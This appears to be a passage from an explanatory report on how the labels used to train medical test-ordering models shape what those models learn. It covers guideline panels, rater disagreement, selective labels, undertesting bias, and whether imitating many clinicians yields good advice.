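Early studies with the method also found that the proportion of inappropriate procedures in an area was generally unrelated to the number performed there, although the researchers had expected more inappropriate procedures in high-volume areas. Fitch and colleagues also cite a study of heart procedures in Britain, where doctors performed them at one-seventh of the American rate. Even at this low rate, some patients had a procedure they did not need, and many who needed one went without.

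The American College of Radiology (ACR) uses a version of this method for scans. Its Appropriateness Criteria, first issued in 1993, now cover 257 topics and more than 1,200 variants (Pambudi and Menolascina, 2025, *Bridging Clinical Narratives and ACR Appropriateness Guidelines*). More than 700 volunteer physicians work on them. Panellists read a summary of the evidence and rate every relevant scan from 1 to 9 for each type of patient (Image Wisely, *Selecting the Right Test and Considering Relative Radiation Dose*). Doctors see the result as one of three categories: usually appropriate, may be appropriate, or usually not appropriate.

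The category can hide a range of opinion. ACR's *Suspected Pulmonary Embolism* includes vote counts for patients who may have a blood clot in the lung but whose risk is low or intermediate and whose D-dimer, a blood test for signs of clotting, is negative. The panel rated a chest CT scan without contrast dye "usually not appropriate" for these patients, with a median of 2. Eight of the 18 votes were for 1, but three were between 4 and 6, and one was a 9. A model trained on the published category would get no information about those four votes.

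The ACR aims to write guidelines that a second panel of experts would largely reproduce from the same evidence and method. Such agreement would show that the process is reliable, but two panels that share a false belief can also make the same mistakes.

### Reviewing cases one by one

Guidelines describe types of patient, and a real patient may not fit any of them. In case review, experts instead read an individual patient's record and judge whether the test was appropriate. They can consider details that no guideline mentions, but they often disagree with each other.

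In *Does clinical decision support system promote expert consensus for appropriate imaging referrals?*, Markus, Saban and colleagues (2023) measured how far experts agree on whether a CT scan is appropriate. They used 100 consecutive CT scans of the chest, abdomen and pelvis from an emergency department, excluding scans for injuries. Two radiologists and two emergency physicians, with 10 to 40 years of experience, rated each scan from 1 (not appropriate) to 7 (highly appropriate). At least a month later, the four experts rated the same cases again, this time with recommendations from ESR iGuide, a decision support tool based on imaging guidelines.

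Agreement among the experts was poor at first. The intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and near 0 when their ratings are almost unrelated, was 0.388, and it rose to 0.572 after the experts saw the tool's recommendations. Part of the disagreement may come from how the experts used the scale, since each had a distinct rating pattern. For the same 100 scans, one radiologist's median rating was 4.5 and one emergency physician's was 7.

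The rise in agreement did not bring the experts closer to the guideline. By their average ratings, they considered 63% of the scans appropriate before they saw the tool's advice and 89% afterwards. Yet in 85 of the 100 cases, the tool did not list this scan as an option. In 65 of those 85, it rated a smaller scan, of the abdomen and pelvis only, as usually appropriate. The experts may have taken that rating as support for scanning in general. The study also had no comparison group that rated the cases twice without the tool, so some of the change could have come from rating the cases a second time.

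These experts' second-round labels would have looked better as training data because they were more consistent, but they would also have taught a model to approve many scans that the guideline does not recommend.

### Hard cases for the definition

A test can be the right one to order even if its result is normal. Suppose 1,000 patients each have a 5% risk and the doctor can order the original test, with *c* = 2. The doctor is right to test them all. Fifty have the disease, and the test finds 45 of them. It also gives 95 false positives, and the other 860 results are negative. The yield, the share of tests that find what they were looking for, is only 4.5%. Heckerman separates a good decision, which fits the decision maker's information and preferences, from a good outcome, which may be due to luck. A reviewer who counted every negative result as a wasted test would mistake 860 correct decisions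 for errors. For the same reason, finding a tumour by chance does not justify a test that the doctor had no reason to order.

Two tests can be equally good for a patient. Suppose a second test has the same specificity but a sensitivity of 0.8, so it misses more disease, and it costs 1.5 instead of 2. For a patient with a 5% risk, the lower cost exactly offsets the additional missed cases. The more sensitive test is better at a higher risk, and the cheaper one is better at a lower risk. Böttcher and Felder give a general formula for this switching point. At that point, a doctor who orders one test and a model that recommends the other are both right, but a label that records only the doctor's choice makes the model's recommendation look like an error.

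A doctor may be right to recommend a test and also right not to order it when the patient declines. Necessity concerns what a doctor must *offer*. If the tired man understands that he might be bleeding internally and still refuses a ferritin test, his doctor has not undertested him. But if he refuses because nobody explained that risk, the doctor has failed him in the conversation rather than in the decision not to order the test.

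The doctor and the model may also have different information. Suppose a patient's record suggests a 2% risk, but the doctor can see that he is pale, which raises it to 10%. With the threshold at 2.8%, the doctor should order the test, although advice against testing is correct based on the record alone. Neither probability is a mistake, because a probability depends on the information available. But whether the test is appropriate depends on what people could know about the patient, including that he was pale, so the test is appropriate and the model's advice is wrong for him.

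By the same reasoning, if an old result in the record would have raised the patient's risk above the threshold and the doctor didn't look at it, she was wrong not to order the test, even if her decision made sense given what she had in mind. How far she must search the record is a matter of judgement, but she isn't expected to read 20 years of notes before ordering a blood count.

### One right answer or several

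Once its values are fixed, the threshold model gives one answer for each patient, apart from exact ties, but reasonable people disagree about the values. Suppose that any *c* from 2 to 6 is defensible in the example, and that doctors will not treat without a positive result. They should then not test a patient with a 1% risk but should test one with a 15% risk. Between 2.8% and 7.2%, either choice is permissible. In that range, asking the patient how much he minds the test may settle the choice for that patient.

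Physicians can disagree widely even when they all have the same information. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, gave 25 US-based physicians 50 written dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable options. One dilemma was whether to hold a psychiatric patient in hospital against the patient's will. The physicians' agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.244, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. In 24 of the 50 dilemmas, no more than 70% of the physicians chose the same option.

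Everyone read the same text, so hidden information can't explain these splits. Differences in values probably explain much of the disagreement, though some physicians may have misjudged the medical facts. The researchers wrote the cases so that values such as patient autonomy and avoiding harm would conflict, and physician reviewers rejected 60 of the 110 candidate cases. The results therefore show that doctors can disagree sharply when values conflict, but not how often they do so over routine test orders. Deciding whether to order a ferritin test rarely involves a conflict as stark as deciding whether to detain someone.

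Chandak and colleagues gave the same dilemmas to 12 language models, ten times each. In 82% of the cases, a typical model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten, and the models were no less consistent on the cases that divided the physicians. So a model's consistency is not evidence that a case has only one acceptable answer. The models' priorities also varied, and four models each gave patient autonomy between 6% and 13% of the total weight, compared with 44% for the physicians as a group. A patient who dislikes one doctor's priorities can ask another doctor, but if a hospital uses a single model, that model's priorities affect the advice every patient gets.

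Heckerman faced this problem with his lymph-node program, which used a set of values meant to represent a typical patient. He found that the program's advice about what further evidence to gather was not sensitive to these values, so he let it give that advice. Its choice of a final diagnosis was somewhat sensitive to them, so when more than one disease remained possible, he had the program report the probabilities and leave the choice to the people involved. The builders of an appropriateness model could make the same check by varying *B*, *H* and *c* within defensible limits and counting the patients whose recommendation changes.

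## How the choice of label changes what the model learns

An appropriateness model needs a label to train on, but hospital records have no field for "this patient should have had the test". Its builders have to use something the records do contain as the label or collect new data. Minimising log loss pushes a model's predictions towards the frequency of its label, so different labels produce different models from the same patients.

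### Six labels for the ferritin decision

| The label is 1 if | Question the model answers | Who is missing or miscounted | Built-in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A doctor orders ferritin within 30 days | How often do doctors order ferritin for patients like this? | Nobody is missing, but a patient whose doctor forgot the test counts as a 0 | Copies habits and oversights |
| Ferritin is low (tested patients only) | When doctors test patients like this, how often is ferritin low? | Everyone without a test | Usually overstates risk, because doctors test the patients they suspect |
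| Ferritin is low (untested patients count as 0) | How often do doctors test patients like this and find low ferritin? | Untested patients with low ferritin count as healthy | Understates risk, most of all where doctors test least |
| A doctor records iron deficiency within a year | How often do doctors diagnose patients like this? | Patients whom nobody diagnoses, or whom another clinic diagnoses | Brings testing habits back, because the diagnosis usually needs a test |
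| Care changes after the test, for example with iron tablets or an endoscopy | How often do doctors act on the result? | Everyone without a test | Treats useful reassurance as a failure and needless treatment as a success |
| Experts or a guideline rate the test as appropriate | Would these raters approve the test? | Patients whom nobody rated, and facts the raters never saw | Copies the raters' mistakes and values |

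Only the expert or guideline rating concerns what doctors should do. The other five labels record what doctors did or what they found.

McDermott and colleagues chose the first label, on the stated assumption that a clinician who ordered a ferritin test by hand would have wanted a reflex protocol to order it. This is a sensible reading of the 1s, but it doesn't help interpret the 0s, which include patients whose doctors never thought of the test.

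A later diagnosis is an imperfect substitute for a missing test result, because a disease that one doctor overlooks often doesn't appear in the records of later visits. *Domain constraints improve risk prediction when outcome data is missing* (Balachandar, Garg and Pierson, 2023) used ten years of data on 54,746 younger women in Britain. Doctors diagnosed breast cancer in 3% of the women who had a mammogram and in 0.05% of those with no record of one. The women without a mammogram were probably at lower risk, but the sixtyfold difference probably also reflects cancers that nobody had looked for.

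The main attraction of expert labels is that experts can rate untested patients as easily as tested ones. Experts can also estimate a missing fact, such as a patient's outcome. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) studies neurological patients whose recovery is unknown because of their doctors' treatment decisions. It scores predictions against the recorded outcome where there is one and against experts' "imperfect but clinically meaningful" guesses where there isn't. An expert's guess that an untested man has low ferritin is different from a judgement that he should have had the test, because the guess gives a probability of disease that someone then has to compare with a test threshold.

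### One clinic, four rates

Suppose 1,000 patients at a clinic have identical records. Their doctors order ferritin for 200 of them, and 80 of the results are low. A research team then measures ferritin in stored blood from the other 800 and finds 60 more low results.

| Label | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ferritin ordered | 200 / 1,000 | 20% |
| Low ferritin, tested patients only | 80 / 200 | 40% |
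| Low ferritin, untested patients counted as negative | 80 / 1,000 | 8% |
| Low ferritin, everyone | 140 / 1,000 | 14% |

A well-trained model would give every patient a score of 0.20, 0.40, 0.08 or 0.14, depending on the label. With a test threshold of 0.10, a laboratory would test all 1,000 patients if the score were 0.40 and none if it were 0.08.

The true rate of low ferritin among patients with this record is 14%, but nobody could calculate it without the stored blood. With a testing threshold of 10%, a laboratory using this figure would test everyone. The doctors tested the right group at that threshold, since ferritin was low in 40% of the patients they tested and in only 7.5% of those they left out. They must have noticed something that the record does not contain. A model trained on the corrected label learns the right average but still lacks that information.

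Real datasets often resemble the second row of the table. *Predicting Iron Deficiencies Using Routine Complete Blood Cell Count Parameters* (Negrini, Pighi and colleagues, 2026) used 32,437 records of outpatients in Verona who had both a blood count and iron tests. Ferritin was low in 44.2% of them. Doctors had already chosen these patients for iron testing, so a laboratory screening every blood count should expect a lower rate.

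### Selective labels

The difference between 40% and 14% is an example of the *selective labels* problem, in which test results exist only for patients whom clinicians chose to test. Balachandar and colleagues point out that, in principle, all or none of the untested patients could have the disease. In the clinic example, the records alone are compatible with any true rate from 8% (if no untested patient has low ferritin) to 88% (if all 800 do). More data of the same kind would not narrow this range.

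The problem also affects how models are evaluated, because researchers can check predictions of disease only against results that exist. A common correction weights each tested patient by the inverse of their probability of being tested. If doctors test one in ten patients of a certain kind, each tested patient of that kind counts ten times, to account for the nine who were not tested. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, combine these weights with a second set that adjusts for differences between the hospital that supplied the data and the one that will use the model. In experiments with intensive care records, this combination estimated a model's error in the new setting more accurately than correcting for only one of the two problems.

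The weights work only if the record contains everything that affected both the decision to test and the chance of disease, which it doesn't in the clinic example. Doctors tested one patient in five, so each of the 80 low results counts five times, giving 400 in 1,000 patients. The corrected rate is 40%, the same wrong figure as before. Ulichney and Coston acknowledge that researchers cannot directly test whether the record is complete enough with the data they have. Researchers can partly check another requirement, that every kind of patient has some chance of being tested.

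Information from outside the hospital can help where weights cannot. If a survey that tested everyone had shown a rate of 14% in patients like these, the clinic could work out that 140 of its patients have low ferritin and that 60 of those are untested, though not which 60. Balachandar and colleagues built a constraint like this into their breast cancer model by fixing the overall rate at 2%, based on national statistics. Without it, the model's estimate of breast cancer risk rose with age and then fell, which contradicts what is known about the disease. The false pattern came from the screening programme. Britain invites women for mammograms from the age of 50, so a younger woman who has one tends to be at much higher risk than untested women of her age. With the overall rate fixed, the estimated risk rose with age.

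The researchers could partly check the result because some of the untested women came back for a later visit. By then, doctors had diagnosed cancer in 4.1% of the fifth of these women with the highest predicted risk and 1.6% of the fifth with the lowest. The method depends on a known disease rate for the right population and an assumption about which facts, such as age or ethnic group, can affect testing independently of risk.

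### When doctors test some groups less than others

In a hypothetical example, two groups of 1,000 patients each have a true low-ferritin rate of 14%. Doctors test 30% of the first group and 10% of the second, choosing patients at random. They find 42 low results in the first group and 14 in the second. If researchers count untested patients as negative, the rates are 4.2% and 1.4%, so the second group appears to have a third of the first group's risk even though their true risk is the same.

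Here the researchers could fix the problem by dropping the untested patients, because 42 of 300 and 14 of 100 are both 14%. In the clinic example, where the true figure was 14%, dropping them changed the estimate from 8% to 40%. The better choice depends on why doctors tested some patients and not others, which the data often don't show.

Researchers have practical reasons for counting untested patients as negative. Tested patients are often a small minority, and a model trained only on them may not apply to anyone else. Some conditions are also defined partly by a test result. For example, a common definition of sepsis requires a blood culture, a test for bacteria in the blood, so a patient without one is negative by definition.

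*Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (Chang, Sjoding and Wiens, 2022) analyzes when this practice harms one group more than another. It defines "disparate censorship" as any difference in testing rates between groups, and "undertesting" as a difference between groups among patients at the same risk. Disparate censorship can be harmless if one group is healthier and needs fewer tests. Undertesting can occur even when the overall testing rates are equal, if one group is sicker and needs more tests.

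Their measure of harm is a gap in how well the model ranks patients, either within each group or across the two. They analysed three situations:

- If the groups are alike in their recorded features and in how those features relate to disease, no gap appears, even with undertesting. The model cannot tell the groups apart, so it makes the same errors in both.
- If one group has riskier features, a gap can appear when doctors undertest that group and miss cases. Undertesting the lower-risk group need not produce one.
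- If the same features signify different risks in the two groups, a gap can appear unless doctors weigh the features in each group as the disease does. A doctor who looks for the typical male signs of a heart attack in women would break this condition.

The proofs assume that the recorded features perfectly separate the sick from the healthy, which real records never do. In simulations with the same assumption, the researchers raised the level of risk at which one group got tested. The difference in AUROC grew steadily as doctors missed more cases in the higher-risk group. It stayed at or below 0.01 when the lower-risk group's threshold was raised, even when doctors missed nearly every case in that group, because the group had few cases.

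The probabilities can be wrong even when the ranking gap is small. In the example of random testing, a model that has each patient's group as an input multiplies every true risk by 0.3 in the first group and by 0.1 in the second. This leaves the ranking within each group unchanged, but a patient in the first group with a true risk of 20% gets a score of 6%, while a patient in the second with a true risk of 50% gets 5%. If a laboratory has money for only one more test and goes by the scores, it will test the patient with the lower risk. Chang and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which such scores lead to even less testing of the undertested group, and the next model is trained on the resulting data.

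They also looked for unequal testing in a Boston hospital's admissions records, which many researchers use to train medical models. Black patients were less likely than white patients to have several common tests, including blood counts and blood cultures, but these rates did not adjust for differences in illness. *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias* (Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues, 2024) made a fairer comparison at the same hospital and one in Michigan. It paired emergency visits by Black and white patients of the same age and sex, with the same main complaint and urgency score.

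In Boston, pairing reduced the difference between white and Black patients' rates of blood count testing from 9.1 percentage points to 1.7. White patients were still slightly more likely to have a blood count or a blood culture at both hospitals, while rates of troponin testing, which checks for heart damage, were about 2 points higher among Black patients. A model that counts untested patients as negative could therefore understate serious infection in Black patients and heart damage in white patients. The study cannot show which group had the right amount of testing. The differences are far smaller than the one between 30% and 10% in the invented example, so any distortion from this source alone would be modest at these hospitals.

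In *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, Chang and Wiens (2024) propose a correction that first trains a model on tested patients and uses it to estimate the probability of disease for everyone else. It then retrains the model on both the real results and the estimates, and repeats these steps until the model converges. Along the way, it lowers the estimates for untested patients who resemble those doctors usually test, because heavy testing makes such patients look riskier than others.

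They tested the new method on simulated patients whose true condition they knew. In one scenario, doctors tested a quarter of the patients, favouring the healthier group. A model that counted untested patients as negative had a median AUROC of 0.657, compared with 0.787 for the new method and 0.815 for a model trained only on tested patients. But the tested-only model was less dependable across different versions of the disease, with a lowest score of 0.623 compared with 0.768 for the new method. On real sepsis records with some labels deliberately hidden, the new method scored 0.620, close to the 0.633 of a model trained on all the labels. The new method also assumes that the record contains everything relevant, so in the clinic example it would begin by estimating a 40% risk for the 800 untested patients.

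Unequal care can distort labels unrelated to tests. In 2019 Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined a commercial program that US health systems used to choose patients for extra help with complex illnesses. Its developers had trained it to predict each patient's medical costs, assuming that sicker people cost more. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients' care cost $1,801 a year less than white patients' care, partly because Black patients had poorer access to it. The program predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so it understated Black patients' needs. At the score that led to automatic enrolment, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients. The researchers then trained new models on the same data with different labels. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group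 when the label was cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions.

### Diagnoses in training, orders in scoring

Singh, Nagaraj and colleagues (2022), at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children, tried to avoid the problem with order labels in *Assessment of Machine Learning–Based Medical Directives to Expedite Care*. They wanted a model to order tests as soon as a nurse had assessed a child in the emergency department, so that the results would be ready when the doctor arrived. They used all 77,219 visits over one year and considered six tests, including abdominal ultrasound, urine dipsticks and forearm X-rays. The inputs were facts available at that assessment, such as vital signs, age, symptoms and the nurse's notes.

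In one study, researchers trained models to predict final diagnoses instead of orders, to keep variation and bias in doctors' ordering out of the training data. The forearm model, for example, predicted whether a child would leave with a diagnosis such as a fractured radius, and a high score triggered an X-ray. This design only partly succeeds, because doctors entered the final diagnosis when they completed the record, after seeing any test results, and a fracture that nobody X-rayed may never be recorded as a diagnosis. Still, the model no longer learns to order more X-rays from needless ones that came back normal.

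When the researchers scored the models, they brought clinicians' orders back in, counting a positive prediction as correct if the child had one of the listed diagnoses or if a clinician had ordered the test. They reasoned that a negative result can matter, as when an X-ray rules out a fracture after a hard fall. That is a fair point, but the rule gives the model credit for predicting any test a clinician ordered, whether or not the child needed it.

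Over the year, clinicians ordered 2,259 abdominal ultrasounds, and 550 children had one of the listed diagnoses. The 2,709 children who had a scan, a diagnosis or both counted as positive. Subtracting the 550 leaves 2,159 children, or 80% of the positives, who had a scan but none of the diagnoses the model was trained to predict.

Against this combined standard, the best ultrasound model had a positive predictive value of 0.86 and a sensitivity of 0.10. The researchers had set a high threshold so that the model would order few scans and nearly always be right. At these rates, the model would have flagged about 315 children over the full year. About 271 of them had a scan or a listed diagnosis, and the other 44 had neither.

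The main results don't show how many of the 271 had a diagnosis. If these patients resembled the positive group as a whole, about 55 did, and the positive predictive value for diagnoses alone would be about 17%. The real figure is probably higher, because the researchers trained the model to find those diagnoses. The published totals are consistent with any value from 0 to 86%.

Singh and colleagues estimate that 11% of the ultrasound scans clinicians ordered led to a listed diagnosis. (The three totals above imply only about 4%, a discrepancy they do not explain.) This 11% is not comparable with the model's 86%, because it counts only diagnoses as successes, while the model's figure also counts the clinicians' own orders. Clinicians would score 100% by the model's measure, since every scan they ordered would count as a success.

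The same rule affects the paper's conclusion that automatic ordering would cause minimal overtesting. The researchers estimated the excess at about 2% for ultrasound, but they counted a scan as excess only if no clinician had ordered one and the child had no listed diagnosis. Even if every scan that clinicians ordered for children without a diagnosis had been unnecessary, the result would still have been 2%. The figure measures testing added to current practice, not how much of that practice was already overtesting.

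The study does support the narrower claim that ordering the scan at once for children the model flags could save most of them a long wait. Most of these children would have had the scan anyway, and clinicians ordered it an average of 163 minutes after the first assessment. Predicting what clinicians will do is a reasonable aim for that purpose. Showing that the children needed the scans would require another standard, such as expert ratings of the 300 or so children flagged in a year.

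### Predicting a normal result

Another approach is to predict a test's result before anyone performs the test. If the result is almost certain to be normal, the doctor might skip it. Xu, Hom and colleagues (2019), in *Prevalence and Predictability of Low-Yield Inpatient Laboratory Diagnostic Tests*, did this using the records of 191,506 hospital patients at Stanford, the University of Michigan and the University of California, San Francisco. The label was whether the result fell inside the laboratory's normal range, and the inputs were facts available before the order, such as recent results and vital signs. For 12 single tests, the best models had an AUROC of at least 0.90.

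Some predictable tests are useless. At Stanford, doctors repeated 6.7% of tests for glycated haemoglobin within 24 hours, even though this measure reflects blood sugar over the previous few months and cannot meaningfully change in a day.

Other tests are worth doing even though the result is usually normal. Xu and colleagues aimed for thresholds at which 95% of the results predicted to be normal were normal. That leaves a 5% chance of an abnormal result, well above the 2.8% test threshold in the earlier example. They give HIV and pregnancy tests in hospital as examples. Nearly all are negative, but missing a positive one can do serious harm.

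In their data, about 8 in 100 blood cultures were positive. The model predicted a negative result for about 92 in 100, and those predictions were right 93% of the time, only slightly better than the 92% achieved by calling every culture negative. A hospital that cancelled the cultures predicted to be negative would miss about 84% of the positive ones. The troponin model was much better. Cancelling the tests it predicted to be normal would remove 57 of every 100 tests and miss 4 of the 33 abnormal results. Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens to those four patients. *Appropriate use of blood cultures in the emergency department through machine learning* (van der Zaag, Bhagirath and colleagues, 2024) sets out a randomised trial of whether doctors can safely let a model guide the decision.

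A doctor who orders a metabolic panel may care only about the sodium, so the order can be worthwhile even when every other component is predictable. An unpredictable result isn't always useful either, since it may not change the treatment. In CLN Stat's *New Handle on Test Overutilization*, Jonathan Chen, one of the study's researchers, compares a prediction model to "just another diagnostic test" and warns that predicting events with no clear response only complicates matters.

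These models also learn only from tests that doctors ordered. They can suggest which of those tests to cancel, but they offer no sound basis for adding one that nobody considered. Their results also depend on local ordering habits. Albumin, a blood protein, was normal in 16% of Stanford's tests and 57% of Michigan's, and the AUROC of Stanford's albumin model fell from 0.92 at Stanford to 0.73 at Michigan. If Michigan's doctors ordered the test for healthier patients, more of its results would be normal even if the two hospitals' patients were equally ill overall.

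### Small choices in the definition

Even among labels of the same type, the timing of the orders counted can change what the label means. The ferritin label of McDermott and colleagues also counts tests ordered together with the blood count. A doctor who orders both at once can't be responding to the blood count result. The ferritin order may instead reflect the patient's tiredness or a standard set of tests for new patients. Yet the model learns to predict these orders from the blood count, as if the doctor had known the values. Counting only orders placed after the result would bring the label closer to the decision made in a reflex protocol.

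A 30-day limit also includes orders placed for new reasons. If a patient has a blood count before a minor operation and comes back three weeks later with heavy bleeding, a ferritin test at the second visit means the first blood count is labeled 1. A shorter limit would exclude that order, but it would also mean that a patient who couldn't get an appointment for two weeks is labeled 0.

Time limits in a label can exclude some patients from the training data. In their sepsis experiment, Chang and Wiens kept patients who developed sepsis between 3 and 11 hours after their first recorded measurement and those who never developed it, but left out patients who developed it later. A hospital using such a model would also have patients who develop sepsis later, and could not identify them at hour 3. Chang and Wiens describe the task as a simplified version of the clinical one.

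A different error arises when doctors can choose between equivalent tests. A doctor who suspects iron deficiency may order transferrin saturation, which measures how much of the blood's iron-carrying protein is in use, instead of ferritin. A ferritin-only label is then 0, although the doctor had the same suspicion and acted on it. Merging the two tests into one label fixes this when the model predicts orders, but not when it predicts results. In the Verona data of Negrini and colleagues, ferritin was low in 44.2% of patients and transferrin saturation in only 24.0%, so a model trained to predict iron deficiency would learn a very different rate from each test.

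A label based only on local orders would also treat patients tested at another hospital as untested. The Toronto researchers did not count scans that children had elsewhere before they arrived, so some of the children with a diagnosis but no recorded scan may have had one at another hospital.

Finally, labels based on test results depend on a cut-off. After the American Society of Hematology's change in September 2026, a laboratory that had used 15 nanograms per millilitre would have to relabel every adult result between 15 and 30 as low before training a new model. This would take an afternoon because the archive holds the measured values, but the laboratory could not recover which tests doctors would have ordered if they had been using the new cut-off.

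## Whether imitating many clinicians yields good advice

Hospitals have millions of recorded orders but very few expert ratings. If clinicians as a group are right more often than most individual clinicians, a model that copies the group could correct an individual doctor's mistakes. OrderRex, a Stanford program, suggests orders based on past ones. Its developers say in Atlas of Science's *OrderRex doctors who ordered this also ordered* that further evaluation is needed to tell whether past practice is "the wisdom of the crowd or the tyranny of the mob".

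### The argument and its arithmetic

The mathematics goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who in 1785 proved a theorem about groups that choose between two options by majority vote. The theorem assumes that the voters are competent and independent, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains.

Suppose three clinicians separately decide whether a patient should have a ferritin test, and each is right with probability *p*. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are, which has probability

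*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

If each clinician is right 70% of the time, this is 0.343 + 0.441, or 78.4%. If each is right 40% of the time, it is 0.064 + 0.288, or 35.2%, so the majority does worse than a single clinician. Larger groups exaggerate both effects:

| Clinicians voting | Majority right if each is right 70% of the time | Majority right if each is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% |
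| 3 | 78.4% | 35.2% |
| 9 | 90% | 27% |
| 101 | Over 99.9% | About 2% |

For a model trained on past orders to benefit in this way, four things must be true:

1. Most clinicians are right about most cases.
2. Their errors are independent, so that one doctor's mistake does not make another's more likely.
3. The model sees what the clinicians saw.
4. The cut-off on the predicted probability gives the same answer as a majority of clinicians would.

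High average accuracy is not enough to meet the first condition. Suppose each doctor is right 90% of the time about eight patients in ten, but only 20% of the time about the other two. These two might be tired women with a normal haemoglobin, which most of the doctors wrongly believe rules out iron deficiency. Each doctor is then right 76% of the time overall. A majority vote among nine such doctors would be right for nearly all of the first group but only about 2% of the women, or 80% of patients overall. Voting removes most of the scattered mistakes but makes the shared one more frequent, so the proportion of these women who get tested falls from one in five to almost none.

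Independence is also hard to achieve, because doctors at one hospital often share training, guidelines and ordering menus. Dietrich and List, in *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence*, point out that jurors and expert panels usually judge from the same evidence. If that evidence is misleading in 10% of cases and everyone interprets it sensibly, they will all be wrong in the same 10%, and a thousand doctors will do no better than one. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, argue that competence and independence are fundamentally in tension. In medicine, a shared guideline can make every doctor more accurate while making their remaining errors more alike.

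### Where pooling works

Pooling several people's judgments can make diagnosis much more accurate. *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians* (Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues, 2019) used 1,572 teaching cases that doctors and medical students had solved online. Each person gave a ranked list of possible diagnoses, which counted as correct if the right diagnosis was in the top three. Individuals were correct 62.5% of the time. Merging the lists of two people raised this to 75%, and merging nine raised it to 85.6%. On cases in a particular specialty, groups of nine non-specialists were correct 85.5% of the time, compared with 66.3% for individual specialists.

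These cases came close to meeting the conditions. The participants worked separately, they all read the same text, and individuals were usually right. Diagnosis also has an advantage over test ordering, because doctors who are wrong may each name a different disease, which leaves the right one at the top of the merged list. A decision about a single test has only two options, so all the doctors who are wrong choose the same one. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Diagnoses* reports that even for diagnosis, combining opinions improves accuracy only under certain conditions, and that the make-up of the group matters.

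A model can also outperform the people it imitates. *Transcendence* (2024) trained models to predict the next move in chess games between players below a certain skill level. The models played better than any of those players, but only at a low "temperature", a setting that makes a model nearly always choose the most likely move. Players blunder in different ways, so the most likely move is often better than a typical player's choice. For a single test, always choosing the more likely option means ordering the test whenever the predicted probability that a clinician would order it is above 0.5.

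*Chess lessons* (2023) explains why medicine is harder than chess for programs to learn. Chess has well-defined rules, so programs can easily learn which strategies win, whereas people only partly understand the rules of human biology, and expert clinicians often disagree. The paper treats this uncertainty as a reason to learn from clinicians' collective judgement, but that uncertainty also makes it difficult to check whether the majority was right.

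### One doctor for each patient

Barnett and colleagues had several people judge the same case, but in hospital records usually one doctor decides about each patient, and a model combines decisions about *different* patients whose records look alike. So a score of 0.3 doesn't mean that 30% of doctors favour the test. Every doctor might agree on which three patients in ten need it, as with the pale patients in the earlier example, and no cut-off on the score could then pick out those three.

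A Stanford study of children referred to hormone specialists shows how far ordering rates can differ from expert opinion. In *A Data-Driven Algorithm to Recommend Initial Clinical Workup for Outpatient Specialty Referral*, Ip, Prahalad and colleagues (2022) built a program that predicts which tests a specialist will order at a child's first visit, so that the referring doctor can order them in advance. They trained it on the records of 2,842 children, and it had an AUROC of 0.95 on 582 later patients. About 48% of its top four suggestions matched an actual order, compared with 37% for a fixed list of the most common orders.

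The researchers then showed 12 of the hospital's 14 specialists the program's suggestions for common referral reasons, and asked which tests were appropriate. Some of the answers were:

| Reason for referral | Suggested test | Children who got the test | Specialists who called it appropriate |
|---|---|---|---|
| High TSH | Free T4 | 60% | 100% |
| High TSH | Vitamin D | 9% | 0% |
| Obesity | Glycated haemoglobin | 40% | 100% |
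| Obesity | Free T4 | 26% | 42% |
| Obesity | Cholesterol and other blood fats | 25% | 100% |
| Obesity | Vitamin D | 21% | 42% |
| Absent periods | DHEA sulfate, a hormone | 17% | 92% |

Most specialists approved of most of the top four suggestions for each referral reason, so the ordering rate is evidence of appropriateness. But a cut-off of 0.5 would omit glycated haemoglobin for obesity, which all 12 specialists endorsed. A cut-off of 0.2 would include vitamin D for obesity, which most did not endorse, and omit the DHEA test, which 11 of the 12 endorsed.

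Clinicians may order an appropriate test less often than an unsuitable one if many children have already had the appropriate test or some need the unsuitable one for another condition. The specialists knew only the reason for referral and worked at the hospital whose orders were used to train the program, so their approval is weak evidence against an error common among clinicians there.

### Learning only from good clinicians

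If most clinicians might be wrong, one remedy is to imitate only the good ones. Jason Wang, Jonathan Chen and others at Stanford tested this in 2018, in a study described in Scope's *How should an algorithm generate recommendations for patient care?*. They rated clinicians by comparing how many of their patients died within 30 days with the number a computer predicted from the patients' records. Of 1,822 clinicians, 397 had clearly fewer deaths than expected and 110 had clearly more.

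The researchers then generated lists of recommended orders for six common reasons for admission, such as pneumonia. They learned one set of lists from patients of the low-mortality clinicians and another from patients of all clinicians, and scored both against clinical guidelines. The lists learned from all clinicians' patients had AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.91, compared with 0.79 to 0.84 for those learned from the low-mortality clinicians' patients and 0.65 to 0.77 for the hospital's own order sets.

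Selection probably failed to help partly because the low-mortality lists came from only 1,046 patients, compared with 5,230 for the lists from all clinicians. If the patients were spread evenly over the six conditions, that is about 170 per condition compared with about 870, so the ordering rates in the smaller group would be much less precise. The researchers describe this as a trade-off between the bias of learning from all clinicians and the variance of learning from a few.

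Mortality is also a poor measure of how well clinicians order tests, although Chen told Scope that it is "the most patient-centered outcome there is". Needless vitamin D tests, for example, rarely affect whether a patient dies within a month, and survival in hospital also depends on many other people's work. The clinicians selected may therefore have been good at something other than choosing tests.

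The two groups may have placed similar orders. *Inpatient Clinical Order Patterns Machine-Learned From Teaching Versus Attending-Only Medical Services* (2018) compared hospital teams that included trainees with teams of fully qualified doctors only. It found some differences in practice, but the top orders learned from each were similar. Chen attributes this to individual doctors' unusual behaviour averaging out in a large group. Averaging would remove habits that few doctors share, but not one that most of them have.

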